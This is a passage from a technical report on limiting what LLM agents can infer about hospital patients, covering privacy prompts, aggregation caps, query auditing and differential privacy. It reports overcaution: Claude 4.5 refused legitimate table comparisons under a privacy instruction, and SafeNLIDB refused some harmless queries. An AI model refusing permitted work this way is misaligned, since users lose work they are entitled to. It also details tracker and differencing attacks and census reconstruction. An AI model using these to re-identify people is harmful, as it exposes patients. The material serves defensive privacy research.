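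A computed answer can still reveal the data behind it. An overrun of exactly nine days reveals the admission date to anyone who knows the planned length of stay. A shortlist with one entry, a neurological unit for younger adults in Harbour, reveals nearly everything that the four tools did. As with any other field, the designer should count how many patients share the same answer. If the number is too small, the tool should return a less specific answer.

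### Instructions and training

The easiest measure is to tell the model not to identify anyone, without changing the tools. Ko and colleagues tested this on InferLink by adding a privacy instruction to the agent's standing instructions. The table gives results without the privacy instruction, then with it. The task score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the agent did what the user asked.

| Model | Request | Shared person identified | Task score |
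|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Ordinary analysis | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| o4-mini | Find a particular person | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary analysis | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | Find a particular person | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 | Ordinary analysis | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Claude 4.5 | Find a particular person | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The instruction is worth using against accidental linking, because it nearly stopped Claude 4.5 from linking records during ordinary analyses and only slightly reduced its task performance. When the user named a target, however, Claude also refused legitimate comparisons between the two tables, so its task score fell by more than half.

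Instructions were much less effective on TOP-Bench, where the secret is a sensitive conclusion rather than an identity. Qiao and colleagues tested three instructions and averaged the results over four models with step-by-step reasoning off and on.

| Instruction | Conclusion revealed, reasoning off | Conclusion revealed, reasoning on | Tasks completed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.4% | 97.9% |
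| Include only what the task needs | 87.1% | 69.8% | 94.2% |
| Include only what suits the recipient and purpose | 88.0% | 71.4% | 94.4% |
| Follow privacy law and policy | 86.7% | 73.3% | 99.0% |

The difference from InferLink may arise because the forbidden act is harder to recognise in TOP-Bench. Matching a customer number to an anonymous reviewer is easy for a model to identify, but in TOP-Bench it has to detect without help that a useful explanation contains something the task didn't require.

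Training a model to notice this helps more than instructing it. Using TOP-Align, Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B first on examples of useful answers that left out the sensitive conclusion, then on pairs of better and worse answers. On 500 new cases, the trained model still revealed the conclusion 64.8 per cent of the time, down from 78.4 per cent before training. The best instruction reduced the rate only to 74.0 per cent. The trained model still completed 97.4 per cent of the tasks, so it had not simply learned to refuse. They have tried the method on only one model.

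Wen and Li's privacy instruction cut average accuracy to 21.6 per cent, a larger reduction than any of their changes to the text produced. The effect varied sharply between models. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest reasoning setting never named the right person. The accuracy of GPT-5 Mini on its lowest reasoning setting fell only from 61.5 to 58.0 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than before.

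When agents withheld the name, 58 per cent of their answers still described the person. One answer gave the subject's research field, the names of two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, from which a reader could find the name with one search. The instruction made agents less likely to come across the right name while searching, though many still did.

All of these scores depend on what the agent wrote. An instruction or further training makes some answers less likely, but the facts that support the inference remain in the model's input, and the model usually has to combine them to do its job. Qiao and colleagues examined models that display their reasoning and found that in 11 per cent of 4,000 runs, the sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Anyone who could read the reasoning would still learn it.

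An instruction also gives no protection once someone copies the results into another model, but a date the tool never returned would still be missing.

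## Limiting what a session can collect

Returning less from each call doesn't stop an agent from making more calls. An aggregation limit caps what a session or a user may collect in total. Ordinary permissions check whether someone may see a field without considering what that person has already seen. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticised the access controls of its day for keeping no "history of information already given out". The hospital's four tools have the same gap because they share no record of past results.

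### Five kinds of limit

The table lists the main kinds of limit, from weakest to strongest.

| Limit | A version for the hospital | What the system must store |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on calls or rows | 120 calls a day for each planner | One counter |
| Minimum group size | No result that fits fewer than 11 people | Nothing |
| Ban on joining fields | Never both district and diagnosis group for one patient | The fields already returned about each patient |
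| Per-person disclosure cap | At most three fields about one patient | The same list, with a running total |
| Floor on the matching count | No result that would leave fewer than 11 matching people | Every fact returned about each patient, alongside the registry |

A planner who deals with 30 patients a day, at four calls each, needs all 120 calls that the cap allows. The cap would stop somebody from downloading the registry, but 120 calls are enough to narrow each of those 30 patients down to one or two matches. A tighter cap would usually take effect too late. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed multi-agent systems for up to 20 turns and recorded when each protected value first leaked. Of 311 first leaks through the agents' behaviour, 188 came between the first and third turns. Only 69 came after the tenth, so a ten-turn cap would have prevented 22 per cent of the leaks.

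A minimum group size can be enforced without tracking earlier calls, but for the same reason it doesn't catch results that identify someone only when combined. All four of the planner's results pass because each fits at least 3,800 people.

A ban on joining fields works only if the designer has found every risky pair of fields and every other field that reveals the same information as one of them. For example, a ward's name can reveal a patient's diagnosis group, and a family doctor's address can reveal the patient's district.

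A cap on how many fields a session can collect about each person doesn't depend on guessing the right pair. Any three of the hospital's four fields leave between 12 and 42 other matching people on average. But the cap treats rare and common values alike, and in a district a tenth of the usual size, age band, sex, district and admission week leave only about one.

Requiring a minimum number of matching people sets a limit that depends on the values returned. It would allow the planner's first three results, which leave about 13 women including the patient, but would usually block the diagnosis group. It can't account for anything the registry doesn't record, such as an inferred occupation, and it doesn't prevent attribute inference when all the matching patients have the same illness. It also applies only to facts about one person, so it doesn't help when a tool returns totals for groups.

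### Subtracting one total from another

Database researchers studied group totals in the 1970s and 1980s, when statistical offices wanted to answer questions about a population without revealing anyone's record. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even innocuous statistics contain small traces of the data behind them, and that someone who correlates enough statistics can work out an individual's details.

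The simplest way to do this is differencing. Suppose the hospital adds a reporting tool that gives totals for any group of at least five patients. The rehabilitation ward has 12 patients, one of them from Harbour.

| Group | Patients | Previous admissions for addiction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the ward | 12 | 9 |
| Everyone on the ward who is not from Harbour | 11 | 6 |

Both groups meet the minimum size, and subtracting one total from the other shows that the Harbour patient has had three admissions for addiction. Raising the minimum to 11 would not prevent this. Nor would raising it to 1,000, because the agent could start with all the patients in the hospital instead of those on one ward.

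An agent could single someone out without intending to. If it runs the same ward report on Monday and Tuesday, and one patient goes home in between, the difference between the two reports is that patient's record.

The second group in the table is an example of a tracker, a group that someone asks about in order to work out the answer for a smaller, forbidden one. A statistician named Schlörer had described trackers built from facts about a particular person. In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that attackers usually don't need such a tailor-made group. Almost any large group T will do. If C is the description that the tool refuses to answer about, and q is the total for a group, then

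q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The first two groups on the right together contain everybody once, plus the people in C a second time. Taking away everybody leaves C.

Suppose a colleague's description of a patient fits exactly one person, and the tool refuses any group that includes or leaves out fewer than 11 people. The colleague can use the patients admitted in the first half of the year as the tracker.

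| Group | People with an addiction record |
|---|---|
| Admitted in the first half of the year | 1,900 |
| Admitted in the second half | 2,100 |
| Admitted in the first half, or fits the description | 1,900 |
| Admitted in the second half, or fits the description | 2,101 |

The last two totals add up to 4,001, one more than the first two, so the patient has an addiction record. Every group contained about 100,000 people. The colleague didn't need to know when the patient was admitted, because the sum works either way. If the minimum group size is n and the registry holds N people, any tracker with between 2n and N − 2n members will work, which here means between 22 and 199,978.

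The tool could refuse groups that overlap too much with earlier ones. If every group has 12 people and no two groups share more than three, an attacker needs at least five totals to isolate one person, because each additional group can cancel out at most three of the other 11. This slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. The tool would also have to refuse ordinary requests, such as a report on a ward followed by one on the women in that ward. Dorothy Denning concluded that, with few exceptions, the controls proposed up to then were either easy to get around or impractical.

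### When a refusal gives the answer away

In query auditing, an auditor checks whether each new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal something private, as Shmatikov explains in the university lecture *Query Auditing*. For totals, the auditor can treat each answer as an equation in which every patient's value is an unknown, and refuse any answer that would let someone solve for one of them. It would not release both ward totals, because subtracting one equation from the other leaves a single unknown.

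The auditor has to store who was in every group it has answered questions about. It also has to make assumptions about what users already know, because a nurse who knows the values for 11 of the 12 patients in a group can work out the twelfth from a single total.

An audit can look for breaches after the fact or try to prevent them by checking each question before answering it. In *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed that a method designed to detect breaches may fail to prevent them, because a refusal can also reveal information. Suppose someone has been told that the longest stay among three patients is 40 days, and then asks for the longest stay among the first two. If the answer is also 40 days, the auditor can safely give it. If it is shorter, it would show that the third patient stayed 40 days, so the auditor refuses. Anyone who knows the rule can draw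 the same conclusion from the refusal.

The solution is for the auditor to decide whether to answer without looking at the true answer. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. The user could therefore have predicted a refusal and learns nothing from it. But the auditor has to refuse more often. In the example, it could never answer the second question, even when the answer would have been harmless.

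A floor on the matching count can leak in the same way. After the planner's first three calls, 13 women match. Suppose two of them attend the addiction clinic, and the agent asks whether the patient does. The tool would answer if the answer were "no", because 11 matches would remain, but would refuse if it were "yes", because only two would. The agent could therefore infer "yes" from a refusal.

To avoid this, the tool could release a field only if every possible value would leave at least 11 matching people. All 13 women would then get the same decision, so the decision couldn't distinguish between them, although a refusal would still show that some value is rare in the group. This rule would withhold a lot of data. About 626 women share the patient's age band and district, which is about 12 for each of the 52 admission weeks. Some weeks will almost certainly have fewer than 11, so the tool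 would have to withhold the week for all 626. It could release the month instead, which leaves about 52 women, but then it could not release the diagnosis group.

A simpler solution is to calculate in advance which sets of fields are safe for everyone, merging small districts and rare age bands where necessary. Refusals then depend on which fields the agent requests, not on the patient's values.

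### Running totals in agent systems

Four recent systems offer ways to limit what a language model collects, but none of their developers measured re-identification with the limit switched on.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, built a filter between an organisation's files and a cloud-hosted model that plans work on them. The model never receives the files, only descriptions made up of fixed categories, such as a file's type, its role and how sensitive it is. Each category has a cost, and the filter keeps a running total B(o) for each file o. It releases new information costing Δ only if

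B(o) + Δ ≤ τ(o)

where τ(o) is the file's limit. Releasing the same information again costs nothing.

Yu and colleagues tested how the budgets performed over time by running 58 tasks in a row without a reset. Average plan quality, scored from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but on coding tasks it fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because those tasks repeatedly used the same files. By the end, the tasks had used up the budgets in all ten areas of work, and the filter had completely excluded eight files.

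A model that uses up its budget has obtained as much information as the limit allows, so the protection depends on a low enough limit. In a separate test, an attacker tried to match a file's description to the right file among 15 candidates.

| Information the attacker used | Cost | Right file chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.6% |
| Type | 0.5 | 33.5% |
| Type and role | 2.5 | 78.6% |
| Type, role, sensitivity and content labels | 3.5, plus 1 per label | 94.1% |

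Yu and colleagues ran this attack without the budget to show why one is needed. They did not repeat it with the budget in place, so the test doesn't measure how much protection the budget gives. The prototype also seems to deduct too little from the budget for each category. The proofs about accumulated disclosure assume a deduction of at least the natural logarithm of the number of groups the category can split the candidates into. With six possible file types, that is ln 6, or about 1.8, but the prototype deducts 0.5. The limit could perhaps be tighter, since cutting every budget by a quarter did not reduce plan quality, though halving the budgets reduced it from 0.801 to 0.639.

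The same method could work for patients. Each person would have one budget, and the hospital would use its own registry to set how much of that budget each field uses. However, these fixed amounts can't reflect how rare a particular patient's values are.

Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, scores a conversation by the types of personal information the user has mentioned. Each type has a weight, such as 0.5 for a location, 0.85 for a medical condition and 0.9 for a date of birth. The score rises faster than the sum of the weights, because every type also increases the contribution of the others. For m types, it comes to

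score = (sum of the weights) × (1 + 0.3(m − 1))

A location and a medical condition score 1.35 × 1.3 = 1.76, which is below the main threshold of 2. Adding a date of birth raises the score to 2.25 × 1.6 = 3.6. CAMP then replaces the personal details in the whole conversation with invented ones before sending it to the model, and puts the real ones back into the reply.

In four invented conversations, CAMP intervened between turns 2 and 5. Panjwani counted no types of information exposed with CAMP, compared with three to six with a tool that checks each message separately. The count of zero is too low, because CAMP forwards messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold. A provider that keeps logs would already have the early details, and could compare them with the invented ones that later replace them. Panjwani did not try to re-identify anyone.

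CAMP would need considerable changes to work at the hospital. It checks what users type, not what tools return, and it has no weight for admission dates. It also gives every location the same weight, whether it has 100 residents or 100,000.

AskWearables, the system for fitness data, has an untested daily cap on how many answers each agent can receive. Kodathala and colleagues designed it so that a refusal depends only on how many answers the agent has already received, not on the data, which avoids the leak that Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim described. But the cap counts a yes-or-no answer the same as a week of readings, and the count resets every day.

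Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeNLIDB*, trained a model to audit plain-language questions as well as turn them into database queries. Before answering, it checks the new question and the earlier ones against written rules, such as a ban on letting a user learn both the names of students and whether they have a learning disability. A user might try to get around that rule by asking for the two lists separately, or by asking for every student without a learning disability and working out who is missing.

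Liu and colleagues tested the model on 540 conversations covering nine kinds of attack, along with harmless conversations for comparison. Training raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.4 to 84.6 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o. The trained model caught 96 per cent of the attacks that asked for everyone except the protected group, but only 80 per cent of those that combined totals or averages. It also refused about 16 per cent of the harmless conversations. On an older benchmark, its accuracy was only 64.4 per cent.

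These results measure whether the model enforces a written rule, but a session can follow every rule and still identify someone. The model uses only the questions and the layout of the database, not the stored values, so its refusals don't depend on anyone's data, but it also can't detect whether a query matches 10,000 people or one. SafeNLIDB could help enforce a ban on joining fields, since it might catch a substitute that a fixed list would miss, but a program that counts matches would still have to enforce the floor.

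### Whose total to limit

A limit also needs to specify whose results count towards the total. It should cover everyone who can combine the results, and a single session rarely includes them all.

Suppose the hospital requires each session's results to match at least 11 people. A planner asks for the patient's age band, sex and district in one session, which leaves about 626 matches, and for the admission week and diagnosis group in another, which leaves about 256. Both are well above the minimum, but the stay code links the two sessions. The combined results match the patient and, on average, 0.8 other people.

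An agent's memory can connect sessions automatically. Lahjouji and Colaco note that facts an agent saves in one session can surface in another, even for a different user, and that none of the controls they surveyed deletes such facts. The new session then starts with the old facts and can still collect up to its full limit.

Delegation has a similar effect. According to *ToolMinimize* (2026), an agent that hands part of a task to a sub-agent typically passes on the full conversation, even if that part requires only a little of it. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may have separate memories and credentials. If the limit applies to each login, a sub-agent with its own credentials can collect as much as its parent could, in addition to what the parent passed on.

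Counting by user closes these gaps if the software passes the user's identity to every sub-agent and attaches it to every saved note. It doesn't help when one person has several accounts, or when two colleagues compare what they found. If every agent reaches the database through one shared login, the database can't distinguish between users.

Information-flow control could help track what a session has inherited. It labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves, so the labels on a saved note could show which fields it contains. Lahjouji and Colaco found no other type of control that covers both leakage across steps and inference across sessions, though they describe the use of information-flow control in agents as still emerging.

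The hospital needs a wider boundary for an outside company, such as the language model's host, because the company can combine results from the hospital's whole staff. The hospital should count everything that any of its agents has sent the company about a patient.

The most complete boundary is the data subject, the person the data describe. The hospital would keep a ledger for each patient showing what every agent and user had received. This protects against re-identification through multiple accounts or information shared within the hospital, but it has several drawbacks.

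The ledger is itself sensitive. An entry showing that the addiction team asked about a patient reveals something even without the answer. To connect a patient's separate stays, the ledger also needs a permanent code for each person, and such a code was the main reason the Italian regulator refused to treat IQVIA's data as anonymous. AskWearables reduces this risk in its own records by encrypting each user's entries with a separate key. Destroying the key makes the entries unreadable, but the sequence of records can still be checked for alterations.

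A shared total can also interfere with care. If the bed planner uses up a patient's allowance in the morning, the pharmacist's agent may get nothing in the afternoon. The pharmacist would also learn from the refusal that someone else had been asking about the patient. Resetting the total every month would make the tools useful again, but the people and systems that received the earlier results may still have them.

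Giving everyone the same facts avoids much of this conflict. As in PlanTwin, repeating a fact the recipient already has uses none of the allowance. If every planner's agent can obtain only one agreed set of facts about a patient, no planner can use up another's allowance, and they learn nothing more about the patient by pooling what they have.

### A policy for the hospital

The planning assistant needs a stricter floor than the calculations so far suggest. A request about a current stay reveals that the patient is in hospital that day. If stays average about five and a half days, around 3,000 of the year's 200,000 patients are in hospital at once. The request also suggests that the stay has overrun, and if one stay in ten overruns, that narrows the group to about 300. Each of the computed shortlists of places discussed earlier fits one patient in 100, which would leave only about three matches.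 If the hospital uses ten broader shortlists, about 30 patients fit each one, which leaves some room for uneven groups.

The assistant should also stop reporting whether a stay has overrun. An agent that asked every day would learn when the answer changed, and only about 55 stays pass their planned length on any given day. The ward's existing software can show planners which stays have overrun without a language model.

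| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| What the planner enters | The stay code and a task from a menu, with no free text |
| What the assistant receives | One of ten shortlists of suitable places, but no age, district, date, diagnosis or notes |
| Floor | Each shortlist must have fitted at least 11 overrunning patients on the quietest day of the past year; the hospital merges any that did not |
| Boundary | Everything that any agent or member of staff has received through these tools about the patient |
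| Repeated requests | The same shortlist throughout the stay |
| Requests for other facts | The same refusal for every patient; staff look in the ward record instead |
| Volume | 40 patients a day for each planner, and one patient per call |
| Group totals | Fixed monthly reports that count each patient once, in groups of at least 11 that don't overlap, with no custom filters |
| Web search | Only the names of places on the shortlist |
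| Sub-agents | The shortlist and the task, but not the conversation |
| Ledger | A coded patient identifier, the shortlist, the agent and the date, encrypted with a separate key for each patient |
| Deletion | Conversations, saved notes and ledger entries together, 30 days after discharge |
| New tools or assistants | The hospital recalculates the floor with their results included before switching them on |

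The volume cap only limits how many patients a misused account could affect. The minimum group size provides most of the protection, and it holds across sessions because repeating a query returns nothing new. Reports with custom filters would also need added noise and a privacy budget, because no minimum group size can stop someone from subtracting one total from another.

The policy makes the assistant less useful. It can no longer explain why a stay has overrun, and a planner has to choose from a broad shortlist with the ward record open. A hospital that finds this too restrictive could run the language model on its own computers and allow it more facts. An outside company would then no longer host the model, but a curious colleague could still use the assistant to identify a patient.

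## Adding noise and keeping a privacy budget

The hospital's policy allows only fixed monthly reports, because anyone who can choose the groups can subtract one exact total from another. If managers need to ask their own questions, the reporting tool can add a small random error to each answer. A single noisy total reveals little about any patient. The errors average out over many answers, so the tool has to track how much it has revealed.

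### Rebuilding records from totals

A computer can work out individual records from enough exact totals. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding small errors to the totals doesn't prevent this. Suppose a database holds one yes-or-no fact about each of n people. If the error in every total is much smaller than √n, someone who asks for enough totals can reconstruct nearly all the facts. For the hospital's registry √n is about 447, so errors of ten or twenty can't protect patients from someone who can ask unlimited questions.

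Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual census records on a national scale in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The US Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion totals from that census, most of them for individual blocks, the smallest census areas. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gives that person's race as white, another shows that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Together, they give a complete record that no single table contained. For blocks with more residents, the researchers used software to search for a set of records that fitted all the tables.

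The reconstruction used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild the block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity of all 308.7 million people. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables. An attacker could therefore be certain, without seeing any confidential data, that those records matched the file behind the tables, in which the bureau had already swapped some households between areas. Without two of the tables on race, the number of certain records was 83 million, so those two tables exposed another 14 million people.

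The researchers then matched the rebuilt records to lists of names, addresses, sexes and ages to see whether an attacker could learn each person's race and ethnicity. They counted a match as confirmed if it agreed with the person's real census answers.

| Attacker's list | Confirmed, as a share of the list | Confirmed, as a share of matches | The same share when guessing the block's commonest answer |
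|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data from about 2010 | 23.9% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Accurate details taken from the census itself | 75.5% | 77.9% | 76.6% |

Critics pointed out that guessing does about as well, as the last column shows. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so the high confirmed rates are poor evidence of a leak. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to an earlier claim of 179 million re-identifications on different grounds. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records.

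Abowd and colleagues answered this by calculating that any other solution could differ from theirs in at most about a fifth of all records, and in none of the 97 million. They also looked at people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common in their block. In the fully reconstructed blocks, 3.4 million such people were also the only resident of their sex and age band. The attack inferred race and ethnicity correctly for 95 per cent of them, whereas guessing the most common answer is always wrong for this group. They make up about 1 per cent of the population, but the attack's success on them is much better evidence of harm than the headline rates.

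The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise. On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned noise from all the bureau's statistics. The order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarser categories the preferred alternative and permits withholding figures only as a last resort. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) expects fewer or less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, bureau officials have conceded that the rule will prevent them from publishing some data. The order covers only the bureau and its sister agency for economic statistics, so a hospital can still use noise.

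### What epsilon means

Differential privacy requires that changing one person's record make almost no difference to the probability of any answer. In symbols,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the tool that gives the noisy answers, x and x′ are any two versions of the registry that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible answers. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much the probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing a patient's record can make an answer at most e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.11, times as likely. The parameter δ (delta) allows a tiny chance of a larger difference, and the simplest methods set it to zero.

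A tool that counts patients can meet this definition by adding a random error to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution, a peaked, symmetrical curve, with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the error averages 10 in either direction and stays below 30 in 95 per cent of answers. That is enough to hide the difference of one that a single round of the tracker attack depended on. A manager who only wants the number of patients with an addiction record gets a figure that is off by about a quarter of a per cent.

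The same noise would make a report on a ward of 12 patients worthless. It would also be too weak for a count of admissions, because one patient may have several. If the hospital allows for up to ten admissions per patient, it needs ten times as much noise.

### Adding up fifty answers

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two ways to total the privacy loss over k answers. The basic rule adds the values of ε, so 50 answers at 0.1 come to 5. The advanced rule takes account of how unlikely it is that every answer will be as revealing as possible:

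ε<sub>total</sub> = kε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in a million, the two terms are 0.53 and 3.72, which add up to about 4.2. The advanced rule saves much more over long series of answers, but it gives a higher total than simple addition for short ones.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced rule, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 50 | 17.0 |

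A total ε of 5 is a fairly weak guarantee. Suppose a colleague suspects that a patient has an addiction record. The answers can multiply the odds that this is true by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, which is about 148 when ε is 5. If the colleague initially puts the probability at 1 in 1,000, the odds could rise from 1 to 999 to about 148 to 999, a probability of 13 per cent.

| Total ε | Odds can rise by a factor of | 1 in 1,000 could become | 1 in 10 could become |
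|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% | 94% |

These are upper limits, and most sets of answers would reveal less. They apply no matter what else the colleague knows or how capable the model analysing the answers is, but they don't cover inferences from general patterns in the population.

### When an agent chooses the next question

Both rules still hold when an agent chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as long as the number of answers and the ε of each are fixed beforehand. Few agents work that way. An agent might stop after three calls or continue to sixty, and it might ask for a more precise total if the first is surprising.

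Rogers and colleagues therefore defined two ways to track privacy loss. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget and blocks any answer that would exceed it. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and shows an upper limit on the loss so far. Adding up the ε values works for both, even when the agent chooses each ε as it goes.

The advanced rule doesn't carry over as easily. It relies on unusually revealing answers being rare in a series of fixed length, but an agent can stop just after a run of them. Rogers and colleagues constructed a filter that saves nearly as much, though with worse constants. They also proved that an odometer sometimes has to report a slightly higher loss than a filter would. For 50 answers, the advanced rule gives a total only 0.8 lower than addition does, so the hospital loses little by using a filter that simply adds up the losses.

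More recent accounting methods track the full range of possible privacy losses from each answer, which lets more answers fit into a budget. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that a filter that combines these exact losses as the agent goes along and stops at the limit can still let the agent exceed the budget. Such a filter is safe for every budget only if all the permitted questions, and all combinations of them, can be ranked from least to most revealing, which almost no realistic set of questions allows. With an ordinary budget of ε and δ, the true values exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of answers.

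Gaussian (bell-curve) noise avoids this problem. Regehr and colleagues note that its losses combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, even when the agent chooses them along the way. Fifty counts with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 10 give a total ε of about 3.3 at the same δ. Either rule gives a larger total for the Laplace noise above, even though that noise has a higher standard deviation of 14.

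### Asking the same question again

If a tool adds new noise to each answer, an agent can repeat a question and average the answers. Averaging sixteen answers cuts the error to a quarter. An agent may repeat a question without malice, by retrying a call or sending the same figure to two services.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called RootGuard. In the paper's set-up, a user's agent holds medical measurements and sends noisy versions to an outside service, which calculates a health risk and may also try to recover the real values. RootGuard adds noise to each measurement once, stores the result and uses it for every later reply. It also calculates derived figures, such as body mass index, from the stored values. These figures use no more of the privacy budget, because calculating something from a differentially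 private result causes no further privacy loss.

The test used eight medical formulas and data from a US health survey. The table shows the average error in the service's estimates of the real measurements. A larger error means better privacy. The service spread its requests over a patient's measurements, then requested all of them once more to complete the task.

| Requests before the final one | Fresh noise each time | One stored noisy value |
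|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Storing the noisy values also made the service's results more accurate. In one comparison with equal total budgets, the error in the final medical score was 7.8 per cent with RootGuard and 20.3 per cent with fresh noise. Fresh noise uses part of the budget on every reply, whereas RootGuard divides all of it among the original measurements and gives most to those that affect the score most. The gap was similar (7.6 against 22.2 per cent) when GPT-5.4 nano handled the replies in a test of 21,600 sessions across all settings.

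These results used an ε of 0.1, but that setting protects much less here than it does for the hospital's totals, because it applies to each of roughly 1,000 small steps between the lowest and highest possible measurement. Two readings a twentieth of the range apart are 50 steps apart, so the guarantee lets the odds between them change by up to e<sup>5</sup>, again a factor of 148. RootGuard therefore blurs a patient's exact reading without hiding whether it is normal or dangerously high. Anshumaan and colleagues also assume that the software has found every sensitive value, and leave free text and sessions with several users to future work.

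The principle suits the hospital's reporting tool well. The hospital could count the patients with an addiction record in each of its 20 districts for each month of admission, add noise to the 240 counts once, and answer every later question from that table. Changing one patient's record affects at most two counts, so with a noise scale of 10 the whole table uses an ε of 0.2 from the privacy budget. Repeated questions and subtractions then reveal nothing beyond what the table already does. Errors build up when the tool adds counts together. A district's total for the year combines 12 counts and has a standard error of about 49, which is large compared with the average of about 200 such patients per district. A coarser table would be better for managers who mainly want yearly figures.

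### Budgets for memories and documents

Two systems apply budgets to information that is harder to count. In *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), the budget protects facts in an agent's long-term memory. A meal-planning app might never ask whether a user has diabetes, but could work it out from weeks of advice about blood sugar. DP-MemView keeps the memories away from the model that writes the replies. Instead, it chooses a general instruction from a fixed public list, such as to give advice that is careful about blood sugar. The choice is random but favours useful instructions.

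Each choice uses up part of a separate budget for every protected fact that the relevant memories could reveal. If any of those budgets is too low, the model gets a fixed generic instruction. With a budget of 2 per fact, the app's whole history of replies can change the odds of any one fact by a factor of at most e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4.

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of invented users who differed in one protected fact. They trained a classifier to tell them apart from 16 replies and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier scored 0.84 when the model had access to the memories and 0.49 with DP-MemView. Tracking the privacy loss correctly mattered as much as the random choice. In one version that counted the loss for only one of several affected facts, the recorded loss was 2 when the real loss was 4. Without the cap, the loss reached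 5.33 by the sixteenth reply.

Personalisation, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.51 with DP-MemView, 0.52 with the memories and 0.43 with only the generic instruction. Part of the gain over the generic instruction may not come from the user's memories, because raising the privacy budget from 1 to 4 hardly changed the score and DP-MemView gave more advice that the memories didn't support. Randomness does little harm when it leads to an unnecessary low-sugar recipe, but a hospital can't choose a patient's next ward partly at random.

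*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents ADLER, a system that keeps a ledger of how much a private document leaks. A small model on the user's own computer reads the document, and a stronger model in the cloud helps write the answer. In an older design, the small model sends draft words for the cloud model to check. This sent a secret six-digit code to the cloud in 5 of 48 test sessions, even though the code never appeared in an answer. ADLER sends the cloud only the text of the answer so far. For each word, the ledger records how much the document changed the probabilities. Once the privacy budget is used up, the document no longer influences the answer.

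The ledger measures this shift in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. These budgets are not interchangeable with ε. A budget of 4 nats limits the cloud's chance of guessing a six-digit code to 34 per cent, and limiting it to 0.1 per cent would take a budget of 0.006 nats. Budgets for separate answers about one document add up, so four answers at 4 nats come to 16 nats. This is more than the 13.8 nats of information in the code, so the guarantee no longer protects it.

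Small budgets also removed nearly all the benefit. On school maths problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud model, the smallest local model got 41 per cent right alone and 83 per cent with ADLER and no budget limit. With a limit of 16 nats it got 2 per cent, because the answers came almost entirely from the cloud model, which didn't have the numbers. In another arrangement, the cloud model wrote a program and the user's computer ran it on the real numbers. This scored 69 per cent and revealed nothing beyond the masked question, so it is the better choice when a calculation can answer the question.

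### Where noise fits

Noise works best on totals over large groups, where an error of ten hardly matters. It works badly on questions about one person, because differential privacy requires that the answer barely depend on that person's record. Randomised response, for example, is a simple method that sometimes gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. If the bed planner uses it to ask whether a patient has a neurological condition, the answer will be right only 52.5 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1 and 73 per cent of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 5 it will be right 99.3 per cent of the time, which hides almost nothing. The planner needs the true answer, so the hospital has to control who receives it.

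Free text has the same problem, and it is also harder to change slightly without making it useless. A count is still usable after adding ten, but a sentence about a teacher who collapsed at a concert has no equivalent small error. Anshumaan and colleagues tested one text-noising method on their medical numbers, and its errors were larger than the scores themselves at every privacy setting. For notes, the hospital still has to rely on redaction or computed answers, or keep the text out of the agent's reach.

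### When the budget runs out

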